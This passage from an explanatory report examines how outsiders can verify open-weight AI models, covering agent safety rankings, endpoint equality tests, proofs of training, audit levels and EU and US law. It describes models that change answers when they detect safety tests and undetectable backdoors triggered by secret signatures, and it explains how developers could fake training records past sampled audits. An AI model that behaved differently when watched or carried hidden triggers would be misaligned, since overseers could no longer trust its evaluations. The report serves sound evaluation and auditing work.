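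Arena, a company that began as a Berkeley research project, released a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models on 3 December. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. Each model ran as an agent with tools in a sandbox without internet access and received every request five times. Other models graded the results. On average, the agents carried out the request in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small did so in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

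MiniMax's model carried out 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If each try had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95%. The model therefore tends to carry out the same requests repeatedly and refuse others consistently. A tester learns more from trying new requests than from repeating old ones, although repetition exposes some failures to refuse that a single run misses.

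Kimi K3.1 Pro came second of 15 in Arena's test, which measured whether a model helps a user with a harmful request, but close to last in Gray Swan's injection test, which measured whether somebody else can make the model act against its user. A single "safety score" would hide this difference.

### Why scores vary

Small choices in how testers run a model affect its results. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in system prompts, the software around the model and how many tokens the model may use. A second team that downloads the model can copy all of these settings if the first team publishes them. NIST's guidance, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should also state the statistical model they use to analyse results.

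The grading method also strongly affects reported safety, according to Failure First's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), from a small project that collected about 135,000 test results. The disagreements between judge models over OpenAI's Model Spec, described earlier, suggest the same. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing the answers along with the scores, so that others can regrade them, unless the answers are dangerous.

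Models' ability to recognize tests is a harder problem. *AI safety*, a news aggregator from AIAIAI.FYI, carries a report that OpenAI says its newer models change their answers when they detect a safety test. Arena's use of real conversations probably makes its requests look more natural, but a model could still recognize a test if the sandbox has no internet connection.

Access to the weights gives outsiders a partial remedy for models that behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another during normal use. They then added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests. The model switched to its normal style even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. They had derived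 the numbers from the model before this training, so the method didn't require knowing how the altered model worked inside.

But the researchers had built the behaviour themselves and knew what a successful correction would look like. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know this, so if the model becomes more harmful after such a change, the auditor may have uncovered its usual behaviour or simply damaged its safeguards.

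### Whether a hosted service runs the same model

A test of the download may not describe what a hosting company's customers get. The host can add filters or its own system prompt, and it can compress the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves money and slightly changes the answers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version itself, but CAISI warns that tests through hosted services could give different results, especially on safeguards. A refusal may also come from the service rather than the model, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, treats the two separately.

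Outsiders can test whether a service, or endpoint, runs the published weights. Comparing single answers doesn't work, because a model gives varied answers to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers. The tester samples answers x from the downloaded weights and answers y from the endpoint, and estimates

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

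Here x′ and y′ are further answers from the same two sources, and k measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions where they match. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so D is zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The downloaded model answers "yes" 80% of the time, and the endpoint does so 50% of the time. Two answers from the downloaded model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from each. So D = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

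With few samples, D will rarely be exactly zero even for identical models. To see how large D gets by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute D each time. If the original D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten samples per prompt. They applied it to 31 endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag only one or two by chance.

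If a hosted model's answers differ from the original's, the test doesn't show why, and the altered model may be no less safe. Matching answers don't prove that the model is unchanged, because the host could change only how it treats rare prompts that the tester never sends, or recognise the test and answer it with the original model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Tests of the downloaded weights can also miss behaviour that appears only on rare prompts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can build backdoors that no efficient test will find. The paper gives two constructions, with different guarantees, for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications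 to approve or reject.

One backdoor method works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, the cryptographic codes that prove who sent a message. The trainer adds a component that checks whether some details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. In a loan application, those details might be the last digits of several amounts. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, so someone who can only send inputs has practically no chance of finding one on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. It doesn't cover testers who have the weights, since they may notice the added component.

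The other construction hides a backdoor even from someone who inspects the weights, but only in simple networks. In one version, the network has a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never changes. A dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, then carries out the rest of the training honestly. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, assuming that the problem of continuous learning with errors is hard. An efficient solution to that problem would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers have long thought intractable, even for quantum computers. A second version uses another common type of network and a different hardness assumption.

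A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the secret key. The guarantee is that any such test has at most a negligible chance of success. A test with unlimited computing power could find the pattern.

The theorem doesn't show that any released language model contains a backdoor, or that all backdoors are undetectable. Crude ones may well be visible in a model's internal activity. The proof that a backdoor can go undetected under full inspection also doesn't cover today's language models, which have many layers, all of them trained. The theorem doesn't rule out making a model safer without finding the backdoor. For example, adding random noise to the input could break a trigger that depends on exact digits, though it is unclear how well this would work for text. The second construction would fail if the trainer had to take the random starting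 weights from a source that outsiders could check.

The result still means that testers can't certify that a model has no backdoor, even when they have every weight. If they find nothing, they can rule out certain failures at certain rates, but they would need evidence about the training to rule out a backdoor.

### What the weights cannot reveal

Outsiders can't tell from the weights whether a developer tested the model for safety or what it found. Suppose two companies released identical weights. One had specialists attack the model for a month, learned that it helps with a certain kind of fraud, and released it anyway. The other never tested it. An outsider might discover the fraud problem by testing the download, but couldn't tell which company had known about it.

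Outsiders also cannot repeat comparisons with models that a developer keeps private. They can measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro finds and exploits software flaws, but they cannot check Moonshot's figure for how much removing data weakened the model unless Moonshot releases the version it trained without that step.

A model's behaviour sometimes suggests past red-teaming. If it refuses one oddly specific request but answers close variants, someone may have found that request and trained against it. But general safety tuning could also have produced the refusal by accident, and outsiders can't tell from it who found the problem, how many others they reported or which ones the developer decided not to fix. For that information, they depend on the developer's records or on testers who are free to publish. For example, outsiders know which of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss OpenAI did not adopt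 only because the two organisations published them.

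## Proving how a model was trained

A developer's records are better evidence when outsiders can check them. Several methods could let outsiders check, for example, a developer's claim to have filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. These methods differ in how much the developer has to reveal and how much extra computing they need.

### Publishing everything

The simplest method is to release a fully open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such models from Ai2 with up to 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published their training text, the larger pool it selected that text from, the data-processing and training code, the logs, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Apertus also comes with its training data and code.

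When a developer releases its training text, readers can search it for terms from dual-use biology, run a classifier over it and read what the developer's filter missed. For Olmo 3, they can also compare the final text with the pool of nine trillion tokens. But Ai2 had already cleaned that pool, so the comparison doesn't show what Ai2 removed earlier. To find that out, readers would have to rerun the processing code on the original sources.

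None of this proves that the published data produced the published weights. The obvious check is to repeat the training, but few can afford to. Training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That mostly covers applying a finished training method, not the research behind it. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded the institute a combined $152 million for a national programme of fully open AI, which gives an idea of the wider cost.

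Even a faithful repeat of a training run would produce slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, attribute this to rounding, since different processors add numbers in different orders. With four significant digits, for example, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1000 when added from left to right, but 1001 if the two small numbers are added first. Someone who repeated the Olmo run and got different weights couldn't tell whether the cause was rounding or a few undisclosed training documents.

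### A run that anyone can replay exactly

Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, a company that trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, to remove this ambiguity. Its software fixes the random numbers and the order of the additions and the data, so that NVIDIA processors, Apple computers and ordinary CPUs all get the same result to the last bit. Gensyn hashed the model's state at each of the 80,957 training steps and published the hashes with the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can rerun a step and compare hashes. If Gensyn had secretly used one different document in that step, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

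The guarantee covers the whole run only after auditors have checked every step. Training took 27.8 days on 48 H100s, so a single H100 would need more than three and a half years to replay it. Gensyn therefore wants many people to check different steps.

Gensyn estimates that exactly reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary training, not counting the hashing. With hashing, it takes nearly seven times as long, according to the company's own throughput measurements. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Gensyn also describes its library of reproducible operations as proprietary, so auditors may have to rely on software from the company they are auditing.

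Gensyn combined four public datasets to train Open-1B and removed web pages with low educational scores, code files that were too large or lacked a permissive licence, and empty documents. It didn't add a safety filter, so Open-1B doesn't show how to verify one. An auditor can confirm all of these steps exactly, but would learn only that Gensyn made no attempt of its own to remove dangerous biology.

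### Committing to records and checking samples

Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, but they could let an auditor examine parts of it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already described a version of this method. A typical procedure now has five steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and records which data it used next. The checkpoint has to include everything needed to resume training, such as the state of the random number generator.
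2. The developer hashes these records, combines the hashes into one and publishes it. Changing any record later would change the combined hash.
3. After the run, the auditor picks segments at random, using random numbers that didn't exist when the developer published the hash.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the auditor checks them against the hash.
5. The auditor reruns each segment and compares the result with the recorded one.

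Because of rounding, the last step usually needs a tolerance. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the error as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the recorded weights at the end, and ŵ is the weights the auditor gets by rerunning it. If ŵ matches w′ exactly, e = 0. If the developer skipped the segment and recorded the same weights twice, e = 1. The researchers set the tolerance at ten times the largest error the auditor found when rerunning honest segments, with a small minimum.

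For one type of image model, whose calculations didn't repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a simulated cheater computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps. The segment still passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. These models had at most about 500,000 parameters, so the experiment shows how a tolerance can let cheating pass, but not how well the method works on language models.

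*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance, so the auditor must use the same type of processor and software. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three falsifications. The auditor drew ten steps at random and caught one falsification, a false report of how much the weights had changed. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds. Separate targeted checks caught the other two. In further tests, the researchers exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The settings and records needed for exact reproduction slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%.

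*Hawkeye* (Xia et al., 2026) reports a method that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA processors on an ordinary CPU. Auditors without matching processors may eventually be able to use methods like this.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a record has N segments, k of them false, and the auditor checks s at random. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

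where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For a record with 1,000 segments, this gives:

| False segments | Chance of catching at least one with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who invented a large part of the training run but poor at catching a small change. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. A developer could also put a small set of dangerous documents into a single segment.

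Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of catching cheating by checking more of the steps where the loss or the weights changed unusually. In two tests where the cheating was a higher learning rate, this cut the time for an equally reliable audit by 49% and 67%. When the cheating was skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer because those steps didn't stand out. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The developer also supplies the figures used to choose which steps to check, so it could smooth them to hide unusual steps.

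### Attacks on early schemes and later repairs

The best-known early scheme, Proof-of-Learning, dates from 2021. Its designers suggested checking the training segments with the largest weight changes, but a cheat can predict which segments those will be. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers showed that false records could pass the check and be produced with less computation than honest training. A cheat can also add small changes that stay within the check's tolerance and accumulate.

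*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed two fixes. First, the developer commits to the random seed before training, which makes it harder to choose convenient random numbers afterwards. Second, because a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen, the auditor checks whether a checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the documents the developer says were used just before it. In the paper's experiments, these and related checks caught every attack on Proof-of-Learning known at the time, though new attacks might still succeed.

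Nguyen and colleagues note that an auditor should also check that each segment of the training records starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the released model. Otherwise a developer could present the records of one run and release the model from another.

It is just as important to check that the record starts at the beginning of training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that trains first on its own scraped data and then on the approved dataset. This would be an easy way to fake a biology filter, since every recorded segment would be genuine but the model would already have been trained on biology before the record began. If the developer has committed to a seed, the auditor can regenerate the random starting weights and check that the record begins with them.

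### Zero-knowledge proofs of training and of scores

An auditor who reruns segments of training has to see some of the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving cryptographically that a computation gave a stated result while revealing nothing else about the private inputs. A developer could commit to a dataset and then prove that training on it produced a particular model.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this kind of proof to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to a fixed model. The proof keeps the weights, intermediate values and training data secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links the proof to a committed dataset and quotas on the data, which comes closer to what is needed to verify a claim about data filtering.

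Proving full training takes much more computation, because the proof has to cover every calculation in every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, and the largest model among them was an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Kaizen, the system that proved its training, needed 882 seconds per step. At that rate, proving the classifier's training for as many steps as Gensyn used for Open-1B would take about 2.3 years, and Open-1B has 160 times as many parameters.

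Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT* proves an evaluation score and not a training run. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't tune the model to the test. It then proves what score the committed model gets. The cost doesn't depend on how long the training took:

| | Proof of training (Kaizen) | Proof of a score (*zkLLMPoT*) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the comparison | 10.1 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
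| Time to produce the proof | 882 seconds for each training step | 131 seconds for one test of 512 tokens |
| Time to check it | 0.13 seconds | Under half a second |

Liang and colleagues estimated the 131 seconds for a complete proof by adding up separate timings of the model's main operations on artificial inputs. The estimate doesn't include committing to the weights, which would take roughly half an hour for a model of that size.

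Proving a test score adds little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and run the test. It could be more useful for a version that the developer keeps private. For example, Moonshot could in principle prove the hacking score it reported for the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without safety measures, without releasing that version. But a hacking test involves an agent taking many steps with tools, which is far more computation to prove than one pass over 512 tokens. The proof also wouldn't show that the safety measures were the only difference between this version and the released one.

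### Attested hardware

Special hardware can provide similar evidence at a much lower cost. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so even the machine's operator can't read or change its contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded into the area. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys, a process called attestation. NVIDIA's version also protects its graphics processors and the connections between them.

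To prove that it used a biology filter, a developer could run the filter program in such an area and have it output a hash of the filtered data. If training also ran there, the training program could confirm that it used that data and output a hash of the final weights, which anyone could compare with a hash of the downloaded weights. The data would stay secret. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a framework like this that tracks properties of datasets through processing and training.

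*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from NVIDIA's system at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for answering prompts, and the slowdown could be greater in training, which moves more data between processors. Many older machines offer this protection only on their CPUs, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says training a large model on those is often impractical. It proposes leaving the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics processors and having the protected CPU recheck a random sample, though here too a sample can miss a small change.

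An audit could use the same hardware. The developer would load its private weights, the auditor would load its private questions, and both would receive only a signed score. Anyone relying on that score would have to trust the manufacturer to have built the chip properly and kept its signing keys safe, which a zero-knowledge proof would not require.

### Whether one model derives from another

Developers often build on each other's models, which can make a filtering claim misleading. A company might truthfully say that it filtered its own training data, even though it started from another company's model that was trained on unfiltered data. Lineage tests can sometimes show from the weights alone that one model was built from another.

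Two models trained separately from random starting weights are unlikely to have similar weights in matching positions, whereas fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Statistical tests can therefore estimate whether two models are independent. Testing one pair takes little computation, according to Casper and colleagues, but charting how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. Even a test that wrongly linked only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 100 false links for every million such pairs.

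Current tests are also less reliable for models merged from several parents, and for distillation, where one model learns from another's answers without inheriting its weights. Somebody can alter a model to hide its origin. Developers can plant an identifying watermark in the weights, but fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model can make current watermarks undetectable. A clear match is good evidence that two models are related, and it can help recover licence terms that later model cards left out. Because tests can miss related models, the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that a developer trained its model from scratch.

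### What a proof of filtering leaves open

Each method would support a different part of the claim that a developer filtered out dangerous biology:

| Method | What it could confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open release | The published data contains little dangerous biology | Whether the developer also trained on other data |
| Exact replay of every step | The model learned only from the published data | Whether that data still teaches the subject |
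| Segment checks | The sampled segments used the filtered data | What happened in the other segments |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The model came from a committed dataset that met a stated rule | Whether the rule was a good one |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The model does badly on the auditor's biology questions | Why it does badly, and whether fine-tuning would change that |
| Attested hardware | A particular program filtered the data, and training used the result | Whether the program missed dangerous documents |
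| Lineage test | The model descends from a known unfiltered one | What data the developer used, if the test finds no match |

Even the strongest of these proofs can't show that a filter worked. Xia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover harmful data that the developer committed to beforehand, because a replay would reproduce the training perfectly. Similarly, a proof would have confirmed that Anthropic's two-stage filter ran, even though that filter didn't make the model any worse at answering dangerous questions. Finding out whether a filter worked still requires testing the model, including after fine-tuning.

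Even if proofs of training become practical, Casper and colleagues expect them to help with safety only in niche applications. Filtering training data could be one of these, because "this program removed these documents" is precise enough to prove. Other safety work is harder to state in a form a computer can verify.

During red-teaming, a developer could hash each attack and the model's answer as they occur, which would make it hard to delete embarrassing results later. An auditor could then confirm that the testers made, say, 1,000 attempts. But the record would look just as valid if most of these were rewordings of a few weak ideas, so someone would have to read the attacks to judge whether the testers had really tried to break the model.

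## Who may audit, on what terms and under which laws

An outsider needs the developer's permission, or a law that compels access, to read a developer's red-team records. Most outside testers still rely on permission, so the developer largely decides what they see, how long they have and what they may publish. The European Union, China and three American states have rules that require some disclosure, but these rules don't cover many open-weight models.

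### What an auditor needs beyond the weights

The fullest proposal for outside audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and co-authors at more than twenty other organisations. It defines such an audit as a check of a company's safety and security claims by independent experts with deep access to private information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. For example, a company might publish a harmless open-weight model and give selected customers a more dangerous version that the auditors never see.

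The invented developer's statement quoted earlier made four claims. To check them, an auditor would need evidence like this:

| Claim | Records to read | A question for the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered the data | The filter's code, samples of kept and removed documents, training logs | Did anyone add data after the filter ran? |
| Trained on the charter | The version used and the training examples made from it | Which clauses did the team leave out? |
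| Red-teamed the model | The testers' instructions, every attempt and answer, the hours spent | Did the testers stop because they ran out of ideas or out of time? |
| Passed an internal audit | The criteria, the date the company set them, the full report | Did anyone object to the release? |

Auditors need the interviews because documents often describe what should have happened rather than what did. They also need time to follow up on the answers. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

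The company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests either, since it could then train the next model on the questions. Auditors can easily keep their tests private if they can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Before the weights are released, auditors need a protected environment, such as the attested hardware described earlier. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

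### Four levels of assurance

An audit that takes three weeks can't support the same conclusions as one that takes three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to trust a result:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can find | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on or off, and written statements from the company | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
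| AAL-2 | Months | Also samples of logs and training data, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff don't follow | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Also the weights of every model, all the training data and authority to examine anything | Most deliberate concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Well-funded attempts to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

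At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on the company's own account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. At either level, auditors are unlikely to catch a company that lies carefully. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they could, but they would need tools such as proofs of training and attested hardware, which aren't ready for this use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

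They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The leading open-weight models are only a few months behind, so they would count as frontier AI. Alibaba or Meta could manage the cost of an audit, but not every developer could. Ai2's final training run for Olmo 3 Think 32B cost about $2.75 million, and an AAL-1 audit would have added 11% to 22% to that. Ai2's audit might cost less because it already publishes much of what an auditor would ask for.

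Open-weight models don't fit this scale neatly, because anyone who downloads the weights can examine the model as thoroughly as an AAL-3 auditor could, but has none of the company records that even an AAL-1 auditor receives. Audits of published weights are also easier to keep current. Brundage and colleagues want audits to expire when a company changes its system, but published weights don't change, so a finding about them remains true of every exact copy. Someone may still discover an attack that the auditors missed.

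### Who pays, who picks the questions and who reads first

An auditor with excellent access can still be lenient with a client. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there are many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

OpenAI pays its assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to a favourable result, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing blog that summarised the company's terms. This removes the most direct incentive for bias, but an assessor that gets most of its income or its early access to models from one company still has a reason not to upset it.

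Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors, much as a public board oversees American accounting firms. Some of the proposal's authors have an interest in it, because they work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that could win work from more auditing.

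On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published its view of what assessors should do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document names four areas to assess and seven principles for the work. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Another is safeguards, including whether they withstand jailbreaks.

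OpenAI says it wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it missed, which is a better starting point than asking them to confirm its own tests. But a company that chooses the areas to assess influences what assessors leave out, and for an open-weight model it is often important to test what happens once the safeguards are removed. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

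Under OpenAI's principles, the developer gets time to fix problems before the assessor publishes, and may ask for redactions. This delay can protect users of a closed model, but with an open-weight model it works well only if the assessors finish before the release. After the release, a delay stops some criminals from learning about the attack, but it also holds back the warning to companies that run the model and could add a filter.

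Readers can't easily judge redactions because they can't see what is missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shorter version of the report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could still hide a damaging finding from the public, but not from its board or any regulator that received the full report.

Readers also need to know how the assessors tested the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose: the system they tested, the tools and software around it, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. The list comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Thinking Machines' one-sentence summary of what Inkling's four outside testers found leaves out most of these details.

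### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Independent testers, whom no developer hired, run many useful tests. In the United States, they may worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules.

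Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* contains one. The company promises not to sue researchers over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy, including under those two laws. It also waives conflicting parts of its terms of service to the extent needed to report a flaw. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will take reasonable steps to make clear that it authorised the research. In return, researchers must minimise harm and keep their findings confidential until they and the company agree on how to disclose them.

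But the policy covers only security flaws in the company's systems and services, and expressly excludes model safety. Someone who finds that Inkling explains how to make a weapon can report it to the company's email address for safety concerns, but the policy's safe harbour does not cover them.

This gap matters less for open weights than for a hosted model, because testing a downloaded copy on one's own computer doesn't involve breaking into anyone else's. The remaining risk comes mainly from the licence and from what the researcher publishes. For example, a team that removes a model's refusals for a worst-case test may want to share the altered copy so that others can repeat the test. It might reasonably hesitate after Meta's legal notice to the Heretic project, which had published altered Llama models.

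Brundage and colleagues want both developers and legislators to create safe harbours for safety research. These protections would cover only people who follow established good practice, so a careless auditor who leaks dangerous material would remain liable.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and its timetable gives the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, such as the one Thinking Machines published for Inkling. Providers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts providers of open-source models from these two duties.

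To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give limits based on the number of users as an example of a disqualifying term. Meta's Llama licence has such a limit, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

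The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can designate a model that used fewer. The provider then has to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove any of these duties, though protecting the model against theft serves little purpose after release.

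A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, signed it, but Meta refused. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

For models with systemic risk, the code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test these models and publish the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This promise covers testing the safety of the model itself, which Thinking Machines' policy does not.

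The detailed safety reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the public still sees much less than the regulator. The rules also do little about people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, and fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

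### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for American state laws. It covers frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and report summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

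New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California gives them 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. None of the three laws depends on whether a developer publishes the weights.

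Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028. The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit requirement a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification.

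A compliance audit is limited because the developer writes much of the standard. If a company's framework doesn't require a test after hostile fine-tuning, the auditor could truthfully report that the company followed its framework even though it never ran one. The audit would still be useful for checking claims about process, because an auditor who can read the records can find out whether a promised test took place.

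Incident reports will probably reveal less about open-weight models than about closed ones, because a developer can report only the incidents it learns of.

### Which open-weight models reach the thresholds

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in pretraining as

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which keeps N low. The table shows how many tokens a developer would need to reach each threshold in pretraining alone.

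| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ (EU) | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ (the three states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 330 trillion | 3,300 trillion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 240 trillion |

Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it stayed below even the EU's threshold. Olmo 3 started from a pool of nine trillion tokens, which puts it far below that threshold. A larger model can exceed the EU's threshold without reaching the US states'. For example, a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than twice the EU's threshold but about a quarter of the states'.

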